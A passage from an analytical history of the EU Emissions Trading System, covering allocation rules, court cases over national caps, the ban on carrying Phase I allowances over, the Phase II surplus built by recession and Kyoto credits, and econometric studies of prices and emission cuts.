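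Under the proposed rule, an existing plant would receive allowances based on its average for 2000–2002 until 2011. In 2012 the base period would move to 2001–2003, and it would move forward by a year each year after that. A plant that closed would keep receiving allowances for about ten years. For its first ten years, a new plant would receive allowances based on its expected output, preferably calculated from its capacity and standard running hours. After that, its allowances would be based on its actual record.

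The delay weakens the incentive to keep a plant running for the sake of future allowances. If *P* is the allowance price and *r* the yearly discount rate, an allowance received in ten years is worth this much today:

present value = *P* / (1 + *r*)^10

At a price of €20 and a discount rate of 10%, the result is €7.71, so the delay removes about 60% of the incentive. At a discount rate of 5%, the result is €12.28 and the delay removes only 39%. The rule therefore works best for companies with high discount rates.

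The ten-year rule also depends on companies believing that governments will keep to it. Neuhoff and colleagues found it hard to imagine a government in 2011 giving allowances to a plant that had closed in 2003, as the rule would require. Åhman and colleagues doubted whether Germany's 14-year guarantee would survive revisions of EU law, and their own proposal was open to the same doubt. They suggested that a second ten-year rule, a gradual move from free allowances to auctions, might be better still. Governments' proposed plans for Phase II still gave new plants large grants of free allowances, which often depended on the plant's fuel.

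### Germany's court case over later corrections

Germany had its own answer to exaggerated forecasts, which was to take allowances back. A summary by the European Court of Justice lists the circumstances in which it planned to do so:

- an existing plant's emissions fell below 60% of their level in the base period;
- a replacement plant had less capacity than the plant it replaced;
- a plant that opened in 2003 or 2004 produced less than its forecast;
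- a plant that opened from 2005 onwards produced less than its operator had declared.

The withdrawn allowances would go to the reserve for other new plants in Germany. The Commission rejected these provisions in July 2004 because they would create uncertainty for investors, and Germany challenged the decision that September in case T-374/04.

The Court of First Instance ruled for Germany on 7 November 2007, in *Federal Republic of Germany v Commission of the European Communities*. It annulled the decision because the Commission had not shown that downward adjustments broke the directive's criteria, according to the court's press office. According to a summary on the environmental-law portal InforMEA, the Commission could check whether national measures complied with the directive, but governments had some freedom in designing them. The court also found that later adjustments did not harm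 the directive's main objective.

The Commission still had an economic point, because the German rule would discourage false forecasts but also weaken the incentive to generate less. Suppose a new gas plant's operator declares an output of 1 million MWh but expects to generate only 900,000. The plant would lose 35,000 allowances, worth €700,000 at €20 each. The operator could keep them by generating the missing 100,000 MWh, which would use up another 35,000 allowances. The plant would therefore have no net carbon cost up to its declared output. *A Legal View on Ex Post Interventions in an Emissions Trading Scheme* rightly links the question to the choice between auctions and free allocation, because the authorities have no forecasts to correct if plants buy their allowances.

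The judgment had little practical value for Phase I. DEHSt, Germany's emissions trading authority, had made no adjustments while the case was pending. By the time it was free to make them, less than two months of the trading period remained and Phase I allowances were almost worthless.

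## 2006–2008: Resetting caps from measured emissions, and the ban on carrying allowances over

The first verified emissions figures came out in spring 2006, while governments were drawing up their Phase II plans. The Commission could then compare each country's proposed total with what its plants had emitted, instead of relying on figures that companies had volunteered.

*An early assessment of national allocation plans for phase 2* compares 18 proposed plans and finds that their totals were on average only about 3% below those of Phase I. The older member states proposed totals about 10% below their projected emissions, while the newer ones proposed over 20% more allowances than their plants were likely to need.

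### One formula for every state

On 29 November 2006 the Commission decided on the first ten plans. The European Commission's *On the assessment of national allocation plans* (2006), published the same day, gives the formula for the highest total it would accept:

ceiling per year = (2005 emissions × growth × carbon intensity) + newly covered emissions

The 2005 emissions are the verified figures, plus estimates for plants that had no verified report or had temporarily opted out of the system. Growth is the expected change in the size of the economy between 2005 and 2010, the middle year of Phase II. Carbon intensity is emissions per unit of output, and its term is below one if intensity is falling. The final term covers combustion plants that a state had left out of its first plan.

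Germany's plants emitted 474.0 million tonnes in 2005, and the Commission expected the German economy to grow by 9.6%. If carbon intensity stayed the same, emissions would reach 519.5 million tonnes in 2010. The Commission's paper lists growth rates for the ten states but no intensity rates. Assuming intensity fell by 12.5% over the five years, the ceiling would be 519.5 × 0.875, or about 455 million allowances a year, before adding any newly covered plants. A fall of 8.8% would offset growth and leave the ceiling at the 2005 level.

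The Commission took its intensity trends from a modelling scenario in which an allowance cost €12 in 2010 and €20 in 2020. It then assumed that intensity would fall by a further 0.5% a year, or 2.5% over the five years, because high fuel costs and new energy-efficiency policies would also lead companies to save energy. This extra reduction, based on judgement rather than measurement, removes about 13 million allowances a year in the German example.

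Using measured emissions as the starting point mattered most where Phase I plans had been generous. Lithuania had issued 13.5 million allowances to its plants for 2005, but they emitted only 6.6 million tonnes. The Commission expected Lithuania's economy to grow by 37.4%. Even if emissions grew at the same rate, with no improvement in carbon intensity, the ceiling would be about 9.1 million, a third less than the plants had received in 2005.

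The Commission defended 2005 as a representative year, arguing that weather and other influences generally balance out and that energy use in the EU had barely changed between 2004 and 2005. It was willing to correct the 2005 figure for exceptional circumstances, but no comparable verified figures existed for earlier years. Using 2005 was the best available choice, but if a country's plants had cut emissions that year in response to the allowance price, the country got a lower cap than if they had done nothing.

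As in Phase I, the Commission also checked whether governments that relied on foreign credits to meet their Kyoto targets had prepared to buy them. If they had not, it now used a second formula to make the trading sectors cover part of the shortfall, in proportion to their share of national emissions. For example, if a state counted on 10 million credits a year without preparing to buy them, and its trading sectors produced 40% of national emissions, the Commission would cut its cap by 4 million. It treated unsupported promises about other climate policies the same way.

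Eight of the first ten plans failed the tests for emissions and reduction potential, and Ireland's failed the Kyoto test. Only the UK's total passed. After the Commission assessed all the plans, the EU-wide cap was about 2.08 billion allowances a year, roughly 10% less than governments had proposed. Two of the largest cuts were 26.7% for Poland and 47.8% for Estonia, according to Process Engineering's *EU Court ruling threatens Emissions Trading Scheme*.

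In the same round of decisions, the Commission rejected long-term guarantees of free allowances, such as Germany's 14-year promise to new plants. It argued that these guarantees favoured some plants over those under the ordinary rules and rewarded investment in carbon-intensive production. Investors had correctly doubted that such a promise would survive into the next trading period.

The formula removed the incentive to exaggerate past emissions, but the caps still depended on a forecast. The Commission based its growth rates on a long-term energy model and its own economic forecasts from autumn 2006, two years before the financial crisis. Using one method for every state made it harder for governments to compete through optimistic projections. It also meant that if the Commission overestimated growth across Europe, nearly every national cap would be too high.

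### Poland and Estonia go to court

Poland and Estonia asked the Court of First Instance to annul the Commission's decisions on their plans, in cases T-183/07 and T-263/07. Lithuania and Slovakia supported both countries, and Hungary supported only Poland. The UK supported the Commission. Extra allowances in other states would have made the UK's own strict total less effective.

The dispute was over who could set each state's total number of allowances. The Commission had calculated the highest total it would accept, rather than only checking each plan against the directive's criteria. It argued that treating all states equally required one method and one set of data.

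On 23 September 2009 the court annulled both decisions, in rulings that InforMEA's *Republic of Estonia v. Commission of the European Communities* (2009) describes as landmark. Mondaq's legal summary, *EU Court Annuls Commission's Decision on Poland and Estonia NAPs*, explains that the Commission had exceeded its powers by imposing a ceiling. It could reject a plan that broke the criteria and give its reasons, but only the government could choose a new total. The Commission also could not simply replace a government's data with the results of its own method.

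Rejecting a government's total as too high is similar in practice to setting the highest acceptable total, since the government will want to know what would pass, but the legal difference affects how long a dispute can last. If the Commission can only reject plans, a government may defend another forecast or propose a slightly lower total, and the argument can continue well into the trading period. A power to set the ceiling would let the Commission end the argument with its own calculation. The judges were enforcing the directive's division of powers, which a better formula could not change.

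Allowance prices fell after the rulings, according to Mondaq. Traders had reason to fear a larger supply, because Poland had one of the largest totals in the system and other states might also demand more.

The Commission appealed on 3 December 2009. Eight days later it rejected both plans again in new decisions, mainly because their totals were too high. Poland then submitted a new plan that followed the method used for all the other states, and the Commission accepted it. The climate commissioner, Connie Hedegaard, welcomed the end of uncertainty for Polish companies, according to EUbusiness.

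The European Court of Justice dismissed the appeals on 29 March 2012. By then Phase II had only nine months left, and Poland had already accepted the Commission's method. The rulings therefore changed who had the authority to set a national cap much more than they changed the size of the caps. They also showed that the Commission's formula could restrain only governments that chose not to challenge it, a weakness that a single cap written into EU law would not have.

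### Why Phase I allowances expired

A tighter cap for Phase II would have achieved less if companies could have used their leftover Phase I allowances in Phase II. Companies could keep allowances from one year to the next within each period, but the 2003 directive let each government decide whether they could carry them from 2007 into 2008. Of the 25 governments, 23 refused from the start.

*European carbon prices and banking restrictions* (Alberola and Chevallier, 2007) gives two main reasons for the ban, both related to the Kyoto Protocol. The Protocol gave each state a fixed number of emission units for 2008–2012 but none for 2005–2007. If a plant used a Phase I allowance in 2008, its emissions would count towards the national target, so the state would have to cut emissions elsewhere or buy units abroad. Governments also had to write their Phase II plans in 2006, before they knew how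 many allowances companies would have left at the end of 2007. A large unexpected surplus would mean more cuts in other sectors, such as transport.

France and Poland initially planned to make exceptions. The Commission allowed this in principle, on two conditions. A government had to deduct carried-over allowances from its Phase II total, and it could grant them only for emission cuts that a company could prove it had made in Phase I. Without such proof, the allowances might be illegal state aid. A government could sell spare Kyoto units, so replacing an old allowance with a valid new one would give the company something of value.

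For practical reasons, a country that made an exception to the ban would also have had to keep it narrow. If France had exchanged any Phase I allowance for a Phase II allowance worth €20, traders would have bought unused allowances across Europe and sent them to France, which would have had to deduct them from the allowances available to its own plants. The 2005 surplus alone was 81 million allowances, more than half of what French plants received that year.

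Both governments dropped their plans to let companies carry allowances over while negotiating with the Commission, which made its final decisions on the two countries' national plans on 26 March 2007. Companies therefore had no use for Phase I allowances after covering their 2007 emissions. The rules for carrying allowances over between later periods are more generous.

| Boundary | Can companies carry unused allowances forward? |
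|---|---|
| 2007 to 2008 | No. Governments could have allowed it, but in the end none did |
| 2012 to 2013 | Yes. The authorities replaced old allowances with new ones |
| 2020 to 2021 | Yes. Allowances issued since 2013 do not expire |
| 2030 to 2031 | Yes, under the present directive |

### The price at the end of a closed period

In December 2005, four months before the price collapse, Ellerman (2005), in *EU ETS Allowance Pricing in the Absence of (Explicit) Banking*, called the break between the two periods an anomaly and asked how it would affect prices. He pointed to random changes in emissions (especially from the weather), the cost and speed of possible cuts, the expected Phase II price, and the supply of international credits.

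As the period ends, the price comes to depend mostly on whether companies as a group will have enough allowances. If they have even slightly more than they need, holders will compete to sell allowances that are about to become worthless, and the price will fall to zero. If they have slightly too few, some companies will miss the surrender deadline. For each missing allowance, a company must pay a €40 penalty and still surrender a Phase II allowance, so it would pay up to €40 plus the price of a Phase II allowance to avoid the shortfall.

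Before the result is known, an allowance should be worth roughly the average of these two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

Phase I price ≈ probability of a shortage × (€40 + Phase II price)

With a 50% chance of a shortage and a Phase II price of €20, the Phase I price is 0.5 × €60 = €30. With a 10% chance it is €6, and with no chance of a shortage it is zero. The formula ignores interest and any extra return traders demand for taking risk, but both should be small near the end of the period.

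The probability of a shortage itself depends on the price. At €30, a power company may find it worthwhile to burn gas instead of coal, which lowers emissions and makes a shortage less likely. Early in a period, companies still have time to react, so the price also reflects the cost of cutting emissions. A few weeks before the end, they can change little, and small pieces of news about total emissions can move the price sharply.

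Traders can also reverse the formula to find the probability that a given price implies. Alberola and Chevallier use such a ratio, which Ellerman and his colleague John Parsons proposed in 2006:

probability of a shortage ≈ Phase I price / (€40 + Phase II price)

Assuming a constant Phase II price of €20, the drop in the Phase I price from €29.20 to €13.35 in April 2006 implies that the probability of a shortage fell from about 49% to 22%. These percentages are approximate because the Phase II price also fell that week. A Phase I price of €0.60 would imply a probability of 1%.

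The verified emissions figures for 2006 confirmed that companies had more allowances than they needed, and by May 2007 the Phase I price was close to zero. Over the same months, the price of Phase II allowances rose to about €20. Alberola and Chevallier attribute the rise mainly to the Commission's determination to impose tighter caps. *Which lessons have we learned*, a review of the trial phase by the French research institute Ifri, also contrasts the Phase I price with a "healthy" Phase II price of €20.

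### What the price data can show about the ban

Alberola and Chevallier tried to measure how much the ban contributed to the collapse. They took daily prices from July 2005 to May 2007 and divided them into the months before and after the first verified figures. They then used a regression to estimate how the daily change in price varied with several influences, including energy prices, the probability of a shortage and the Commission's official exchanges with the French and Polish governments about their plans.

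They first tested whether the price followed the path that economic theory predicts when companies can store allowances freely. The price should then rise at about the rate of interest, plus any reward for risk. If traders expected it to rise faster, they would buy allowances now and keep them, which would raise today's price until they no longer expected the faster rise. The data did not fit this path in either period.

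After April 2006, price changes had a statistically significant relationship with the probability of a shortage and with the French exchanges, but not with the Polish exchanges. Before then, the probability of a shortage had no significant effect. The researchers take this as a sign that traders learned to pay attention to the cap once they had reliable data.

These results are weaker evidence than they appear. The estimated probability of a shortage is calculated from the price of Phase I allowances for delivery in December 2007, so it tends to rise on days when other Phase I prices rise. The French result is also puzzling because its coefficient is positive, at about 0.03, which means that daily price changes were about 3 percentage points higher at the times the French variable marks. If news of the ban lowered the price, one would expect a negative coefficient. Alberola and Chevallier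 nevertheless interpret the result as evidence that the ban helped push prices down.

The result for Poland differs between versions of the study. The abstract of a later version, also titled *European Carbon Prices and Banking Restrictions*, reports statistical evidence that both the French and the Polish decisions contributed to the low prices. Because the result changed, the study can't establish how much either announcement mattered.

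The prices of allowances for the two periods at the same time are much stronger evidence. In spring 2007 a Phase I allowance cost almost nothing, while an allowance for December 2008 cost about €20. If Phase I allowances had also been valid in the second period, traders could have bought them, held them until then and made a large profit. Their buying would have closed the gap, apart from interest. The gap could persist only because Phase I allowances expired.

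The Phase I price fell to near zero only because companies had surplus allowances and the ban made that surplus useless after Phase I. If companies had been short of allowances at the end of 2007, the same ban would have pushed the price towards €60.

### What the ban saved and what it cost

With the Phase I price near zero, companies had almost no reason to make even cheap emissions cuts in 2007. Suppose a power company could save a tonne of carbon dioxide for €5 by burning gas instead of coal. The allowance this freed would have been worth almost nothing in 2007 but €20 in 2008. The ban on carrying allowances over therefore encouraged companies to skip €5 cuts in 2007 and pay up to €20 a tonne for cuts in 2008.

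The damage was smaller for long-lived investments. A company that installed a more efficient boiler in 2007 would still benefit from it throughout Phase II. But companies that had cut emissions early and kept the spare allowances lost the value of those allowances, which taught them to be careful about acting ahead of a future cap. Alberola and Chevallier cite a simulation game by Ehrhart and colleagues (2005) that predicted this pattern of too little investment and low prices in 2005–2007, followed by a price peak and too much investment in 2008–2009.

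The ban permanently removed unused Phase I allowances from the system. If the surplus of 81 million allowances that Ellerman and Buchner found for 2005 had recurred in 2006 and 2007, about 240 million would have been left at the end of Phase I, or about 2.3% of the Phase II cap. The surplus could have been about twice as large if it included allowances that governments had not yet released.

As a simplified example, suppose the cap is 100 million tonnes in each of two periods. With a ban on carrying allowances over, the price in the first period falls to zero and plants emit 96 million tonnes. Without the ban, the price stays positive and plants cut emissions further, to 94 million.

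| Rule, with amounts in millions | Emissions in first period | Allowances usable in second period | Total emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No carrying over | 96 | 100 | 196 |
| Free carrying over | 94 | 106 | 200 |
| Carrying over, with the same number deducted from the new cap | 94 | 100 | 194 |

The totals assume that companies eventually use all the allowances in the second period. The ban reduces total emissions by 4 million tonnes compared with free carrying over, even though plants emit more in the first period. The third rule reduces total emissions further because it keeps the incentive for early cuts without adding to the later supply of allowances.

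In theory, the deduction that the Commission demanded of France and Poland was better for the climate than a complete ban. But every allowance that a company carried over would have left one fewer for other plants in the same country, and governments could not know how many would be carried over when they divided up their Phase II totals. Companies with inflated Phase I grants would also have gained at the expense of those with strict ones, unless officials could tell real cuts from over-allocation at each plant. Experience in 2005 had shown how difficult that would be. The ban was therefore a defensible way to end a trial period whose caps were not based on verified data.

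The ban on carrying allowances over would have been much harder to defend as a permanent rule. Prices could have fallen to zero or spiked at the end of every period, and companies would have had little reason to cut emissions further than the current cap required. From Phase II onwards, the directive therefore obliged governments to let companies keep unused allowances.

This placed a floor under the price. If traders in 2012 expected an allowance to be worth €10 in 2015 and wanted a return of 10% a year, they would pay about €7.50 for it, even if nobody needed it in 2012. The drawback was that a mistake in one period's cap could now affect the next. When the recession left companies with far more Phase II allowances than they needed, they could keep the excess and use it in Phase III.

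## 2008–2013: How recession and international credits built a surplus of two billion allowances

Phase II began with a shortage in 2008, when plants emitted 2,100 million tonnes but governments issued only 1,994 million allowances. Companies covered most of the gap with 82 million international credits and the rest by borrowing from the allowances they received in early 2009. Supply exceeded emissions in each of the next four years. By the end of 2012 the surplus was almost two billion allowances, enough to cover more than a year of the plants' emissions.

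### The balance year by year

The figures for 2008–2011 come from the European Commission's *Information provided on the functioning of the EU Emissions Trading System* (2012), which draws on the EU's transaction log, the central record of allowances. The 2012 figures for emissions and the surplus come from the Commission's *EU ETS* (2013), and the number of credits for 2012 comes from Scoop's *New Data Shows Record Use of Dubious Carbon Credits*, which reports Commission data.

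| Year | Allowances issued | Credits surrendered | Verified emissions | Change in surplus | Running balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 1,994 | 82 | 2,100 | −24 | −24 |
| 2009 | 2,024 | 81 | 1,860 | +244 | 220 |
| 2010 | 2,070 | 134 | 1,919 | +285 | 505 |
| 2011 | 2,084 | 252 | 1,886 | +450 | 955 |
| 2012 | about 2,400 | 503 | 1,867 | about +1,000 | almost 2,000 |

Amounts are in millions, and rounding explains small differences. The 2012 figure for allowances is only implied by the other numbers in the row, and it includes Phase III allowances that the authorities sold early. The row labelled "cumulative surplus" in the European Commission's *The state of the European carbon market in 2012* (2012) contains yearly changes, which add up to the running balance shown here.

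Emissions within the trading system fell by 11.4% in 2009, while the EU's economy shrank by 4.3%. Emissions outside the system fell by only about 4%. The system covers industries that suffer badly in a recession, such as steel, and the power stations that supply them. Emissions within the system rose by 3% in 2010 and then declined again.

Governments had fixed the caps before the crisis, so supply did not fall with demand. It rose slightly because new plants drew free allowances from the national reserves and governments auctioned 87 million allowances in 2011, up from 44 million in 2008. Over Phase II, emissions were 9.7 billion tonnes under a cap of 10.5 billion, according to the campaign group Sandbag's *New emissions data builds pressure to rescue Europe's failing emissions trading scheme* (2013).

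If emissions had stayed at their 2008 level, plants would have emitted 8,400 million tonnes from 2008 to the end of 2011, and the allowances issued would have been 229 million too few. Actual emissions were 635 million tonnes lower, and companies used 549 million credits, which together turned the shortage into a surplus of 955 million. Renewable energy, fuel prices and the allowance price affected emissions as well as the recession. Credits contributed almost as much to the surplus as the whole fall in emissions, and would have produced a surplus of 320 million without it.

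### How a credit adds to the surplus

Under the Kyoto Protocol, a project could earn one credit for each tonne of emissions it avoided. The Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) gave credits to projects in developing countries, while Joint Implementation (JI) covered projects in countries with Kyoto targets. Governments let companies in the EU ETS use both types of credit to keep compliance costs down. Each government set a limit in its national allocation plan on the credits a plant could use, as a percentage of the plant's allowances.

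Suppose a plant emits 100,000 tonnes, receives 100,000 free allowances and may use credits for up to 10% of that number. Its operator buys 10,000 credits at €4 each and surrenders them with 90,000 allowances, which leaves 10,000 allowances spare. If an allowance costs €7, the operator can sell the spare ones at once and gain €30,000 without changing anything at the plant. If it keeps them, the surplus grows by 10,000.

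Credits were always cheaper than allowances, according to *Use of Kyoto credits by European industrial installations* (Stephan, Bellassen and Alberola, 2014), although such trades would be expected to bring the two prices together. The paper attributes the early gap to differences in what buyers and sellers knew, and the later gap to an EU-wide ceiling of about 1,650 million credits. Once sellers could see that they would have more credits than European companies were allowed to use, they had to compete for the remaining room under the ceiling. The price of credits eventually fell close to zero, according to Stephan and Bellassen in *EU ETS and Kyoto credits*.

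The limit on international credits applied to the whole of 2008–2020, and companies could largely choose when to use their share. In Phase II, the first five of those thirteen years, they surrendered 675 million CDM credits and 383 million JI credits, about 64% of the limit.

Credits' share of the surplus depends on which allowances are counted. The French climate research institute I4CE's *The EU ETS as bellwether of a flawed European Internal Energy Market* (2013) gives an excess of 1,425 million for Phase II, of which credits made up 74%. The Commission's figure of almost two billion includes Phase III allowances, and credits made up only a little over half of it. The Commission also estimated that in 2020, when companies would have used most of the remaining credits, the surplus would be only about a quarter as large without any credits.

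### The ban on industrial gas credits

Many CDM credits came from destroying HFC-23, a by-product of making a refrigerant. Over a century, a tonne of this gas warms the climate more than 10,000 times as much as a tonne of carbon dioxide, so destroying one tonne earned over 10,000 credits. These credits could be worth far more than the destruction cost. The Commission described the result as "too limited mitigation for too much money". By early 2012, HFC-23 projects had produced 45% of all CDM credits issued. Another 22% came from projects that destroyed nitrous oxide.

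In early 2011 the EU decided to bar credits from HFC-23 projects and from nitrous oxide projects at plants making adipic acid, an ingredient of nylon. New CDM projects would also have to be in the least-developed countries. But companies could still use the industrial gas credits for their 2012 emissions, which they had to cover by April 2013. Holders therefore had two years to use the credits before they became worthless in Europe.

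The supply of credits was already growing. The United Nations issued between 123 and 132 million CDM credits a year in 2008–2010 and 320 million in 2011. Companies surrendered almost twice as many credits for 2011 as for 2010, and the number doubled again for 2012. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2014) concludes that the ban sped up the inflow. In principle, companies could have used fewer credits during the recession and saved their entitlement for later, but the deadline encouraged them to use credits when Europe needed them least. An immediate ban would have avoided the rush, although it would have hurt companies that had bought the credits in good faith.

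JI credits, which made up more than half of the credits surrendered for 2012, were also doubtful. Scoop quotes Eva Filzmoser, the director of the campaign group Carbon Market Watch, as saying that 95% of all JI credits came from "track one". Under this procedure, the host country approved its own projects without international oversight.

The quality of a credit matters for the climate but not for the size of the surplus. If the project really avoided a tonne of emissions, the credit lets a European plant emit that tonne instead, and global emissions stay the same. If the project would have gone ahead anyway, global emissions rise by a tonne. Either way, Europe has one more spare allowance. Carbon Market Watch's *International offsets undermine European climate goals* (2012) claims that credits would add 1.6 billion tonnes to emissions by 2020. This is nearly the entire ceiling on credits,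 so it could be right for global emissions only if almost every credit were worthless. That seems too strong, though many probably were.

### Why the authorities sold Phase III allowances early

The surplus doubled in 2012 partly because the authorities began selling allowances from the next phase. They did so to prevent a shortage that power companies had warned about.

Power companies sell much of their electricity up to three years ahead and often buy the allowances for it at the same time, which is called hedging. The Commission gives the example of a company that emits 100 tonnes a year and receives 99 free allowances a year until 2012, then none. It sells a quarter of its electricity two years ahead and another quarter one year ahead.

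- Until 2010 it needs to buy only 1 allowance a year.
- In 2011 it sells electricity for 2013 and must buy 25 more, making 26.
- In 2012 it sells electricity for both 2013 and 2014, so it must buy 51.
- From 2013 it buys 100 a year, but the authorities now auction 99 a year.

The company therefore needs 75 extra allowances before the auctions that replace its free allocation begin. The Commission thought this demand would probably reach hundreds of millions of allowances across Europe by the end of 2012.

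In 2011 the Commission therefore decided to auction 120 million Phase III allowances a year early. An allowance then cost about €15, and the Commission's economists expected the EU economy to grow by 1.9% in 2012. By February 2012 they expected no growth. The decision was reasonable at the time, but like the Phase II caps, it depended on a forecast that proved too optimistic.

The European Investment Bank was also selling 300 million allowances from the Phase III new entrants' reserve to finance carbon capture and renewable energy projects. It planned to sell 200 million by October 2012 and the rest by the end of 2013. Finally, governments could sell the allowances left in their Phase II reserves for new plants, which the Commission put at over 100 million. The Commission expected the three sources to add about 500 million allowances by the end of 2013.

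The early auctions did not increase the total supply across the two phases, because the Commission planned to deduct 60 million allowances from the auctions in each of 2013 and 2014. The investment bank's allowances were also part of the Phase III cap. However, governments could have cancelled their leftover Phase II allowances instead of selling them, so these sales did increase the long-term supply. The surplus passed 2.1 billion at the end of 2013, according to Agence Europe's *Emissions down in 2013, but surplus quotas up* (2014).

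### Which companies held the surplus

Power producers typically received fewer free allowances than they needed, even though the market was oversupplied. Preliminary figures from the energy data company Enerdata show that in 2012 all plants together emitted 164 million tonnes less than their free allowances covered. If power producers were short, manufacturers must have had more than 164 million spare allowances in that year alone. Germany and the UK were the only countries whose plants emitted more than their free allowances covered.

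Surpluses were probably largest in industries where output fell most, such as steel. Suppose a steelworks receives 1 million free allowances a year and normally emits about 1 million tonnes. In 2009 it loses orders and emits only 700,000 tonnes, which leaves it with 300,000 spare allowances even though it has not made its process cleaner. At €14 each, they are worth €4.2 million. If it keeps them until mid-2013, when the price is below €5, they are worth less than €1.5 million. The profit from free allowances therefore depended heavily on when a company sold them. This profit was also a kind of compensation for lost sales, though no government had intended that.

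Berghmans and Alberola (2013) estimate that power companies covered about 65% of their shortfall with credits rather than by buying these spare allowances. This left manufacturers with more allowances to keep or sell to companies that were hedging.

Stephan and colleagues estimate that plants saved between €4 billion and €20 billion by using credits. The lower figure works out to about €4 a credit, a plausible difference between the prices of credits and allowances. The upper figure works out to about €19 a credit, which is more than an allowance cost for most of Phase II, so it must include some other gain, presumably the lower price that companies paid for allowances because credits were available.

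### Why the price fell

An allowance cost almost €30 in mid-2008. The price halved around the turn of the year, as the financial crisis spread, then mostly stayed between €12 and €16 from early 2009 until mid-2011. It fell below €10 that autumn and below €5 by mid-2013. Companies could bank their allowances for Phase III, which kept the price from falling to zero as it had in 2007.

The size of the surplus does not explain the timing of the price falls very well. The price barely moved as the surplus grew to 505 million allowances by the end of 2010, and then halved in 2011. The Commission notes that this second fall coincided with the record inflow of credits and a weaker economy, but considers it impossible to say how much each contributed.

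Koch, Fuss and colleagues (2014), in *Causes of the EU ETS price drop*, studied why the allowance price fell, using monthly data from January 2008 to October 2013. They used a regression to relate changes in the price to fuel prices, an index of business and consumer confidence, wind and solar power, hydropower and the number of CDM credits issued in the previous month.

Economic confidence had the strongest influence on the allowance price: a 1% fall in the confidence index was associated with a price fall of about 1.2%. A 1% increase in wind and solar output was associated with a price fall of only 0.11–0.15%, although earlier simulations had suggested that renewables lowered the price by €46 in 2008 and more than €100 in 2010. The effect of international credits was statistically significant but tiny. Together, these factors explained only about 10% of the variation in monthly price changes,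 and economic conditions accounted for about 40% of the explained variation.

I4CE points out that legislators had already allowed for the expected growth of renewables when they set the cap, so only growth beyond the targets could add to the surplus. It estimates that this extra growth added 120 million tonnes in 2008–2014, or about 6% of the surplus.

The result for credits is less secure. Koch and colleagues had no monthly data on how many credits European companies surrendered, so they used the number of CDM credits issued worldwide. Only about half of these had gone to the EU ETS by early 2012, and the data leave out JI credits. Even a large inflow might have had little effect on the price at the time, because traders knew the ceiling on credits and may have expected companies to use all of it by 2020. If so, using the credits earlier would change when the surplus appeared but not how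 many allowances would eventually be available.

A study publicised by the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research found that the recession and renewables explain at most 10% of the month-to-month variation in the carbon price. The institute's press release, *Carbon price drop*, subtitled "recession innocent", wrongly applies that figure to the total fall in price over five years. Suppose a growing surplus lowers the price by 2% every month, while other news moves it up or down by 10% at random. After five years, the surplus has cut the price by 70%, but it explains none of the variation between months because its effect is the same in every month. A regression of this kind could therefore miss a major cause of the long fall.

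The main rival explanation is that traders doubted whether future caps would be strict. Someone who expects an allowance to cost €30 in 2020, and wants a return of 10% a year, would pay about €15 for it in 2013. If there is an even chance that governments will loosen the rules and the 2020 price will be €5, the expected 2020 price is €17.50 and the allowance is worth about €9 in 2013, a fall of 40% without any change in the surplus.

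Koch and colleagues tested for such doubt by adding eight political events to the regression, including the ban on industrial gas credits and the proposal to postpone auctions. This raised the share of variation explained to 44%. The price fell in the months they assigned to the postponement proposal and to the Commission's report on lasting reforms, although both pointed to tighter supply. Koch and colleagues suggest that traders did not believe the EU would carry out its plans.

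This is weak evidence, as Koch and colleagues partly acknowledge. Each event has its own variable for a single month, which absorbs all of that month's unexplained price change, whatever its cause. Adding variables for eight months with large price movements would raise the share of price variation explained even if the events had no effect. The dates are uncertain too. Koch and colleagues place the report on reforms in December 2012, but the Commission published it on 14 November, the same day as its detailed proposal to postpone auctions.

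Later work has not settled on one cause either. *Reasons for the price drop* (Hirth, 2017) lists policy interventions, a lack of credibility and the recession as causes. The surplus and doubt about future caps probably reinforced each other. When allowances are scarce, companies must pay for emission cuts now, whatever they think of future policy. With two billion spare allowances, companies as a group had little immediate need to cut emissions, so the price depended mainly on how scarce they expected allowances to be in the 2020s. Legislators had set a default path for the cap after 2020, but they could still change it.

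## 2005–2017: Whether emissions fell while allowances were cheap

Emissions under the cap continued to fall even while companies held two billion spare allowances, which seemed to give them little reason to cut. Bogachev and Venmans (2026), in *The effect of the EU Emission Trading Scheme on emissions*, calculate that by 2024 emissions under the cap were 50% below their 2005 level, while emissions from the rest of the economy had fallen by 17%. Both had been roughly stable before 2005.

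This contrast does not measure the effect of the trading system, because other changes affected factories and power stations differently from cars and farms. Factories lost business to Chinese competitors and closed during the financial crisis. Subsidised wind and solar power replaced coal, and changes in gas prices altered how much coal power stations burned. The early estimates for 2005–2007 compared actual emissions with a forecast, but later researchers could look for a control group that faced the same conditions without a carbon price.

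### Plants on either side of the threshold

A combustion plant must join the system if it can burn fuel at a rate of more than 20 megawatts. *Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change?* (Colmer, Martin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two companies with 30 megawatts each. One has plants of 25 and 5 megawatts, so it needs allowances for the larger plant. The other has two plants of 15 megawatts and needs none. The companies may otherwise be very similar.

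Researchers match regulated companies or plants with similar unregulated ones and use a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the unregulated group's emissions from the change in the regulated group's. If emissions fall by 20% in the regulated group and 8% in the other, the estimated effect is a cut of 12 percentage points. A recession that affects both groups equally does not change the estimate. The method assumes that without the trading system, emissions in both groups would have changed by the same percentage, an assumption known as parallel trends.

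Colmer and colleagues used official French surveys of manufacturers' fuel use from 1996 to 2012. They matched 149 regulated firms with unregulated firms in the same sector that had similar emissions, size, energy use and imports in 2000. Emissions in the two groups had followed similar trends before 2005. Relative to the unregulated firms, the regulated firms' emissions fell by 14% in Phase I and by 16% in Phase II. Controlling for local and industry unemployment, in case the recession hit the groups differently, lowered the Phase II figure to 14.5%.

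The matches were far from perfect, since a typical regulated firm in 2000 still emitted about 2.6 times as much as its match. When Colmer and colleagues required the groups to be nearly identical, they lost almost half the sample and found no statistically significant effect. Their estimate also rose from 8–12% in an earlier discussion paper to 14–16% in the published article. Some effect is likely, but its estimated size depends on which firms the researchers compare.

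Dechezleprêtre, Nachtigall and Venmans (2022), in *The joint impact of the European Union emissions trading system*, used the same approach for plants in France, the Netherlands, Norway and the UK, where even fairly small plants must report their emissions. They found that the system cut emissions by about 10% in 2005–2012. *The European Union Emissions Trading System and its economic and environmental impacts*, the OECD's summary of the 2018 version, gives cuts of 6% in Phase I and 15% in Phase II, from a sample of 408 plants. The overall result was significant only at the 10% level, so the 95% confidence interval just includes zero.

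Several problems affect all such comparisons:

- Large power stations have no unregulated counterparts, so the method says least about the sector that contributed most to the fall in emissions.
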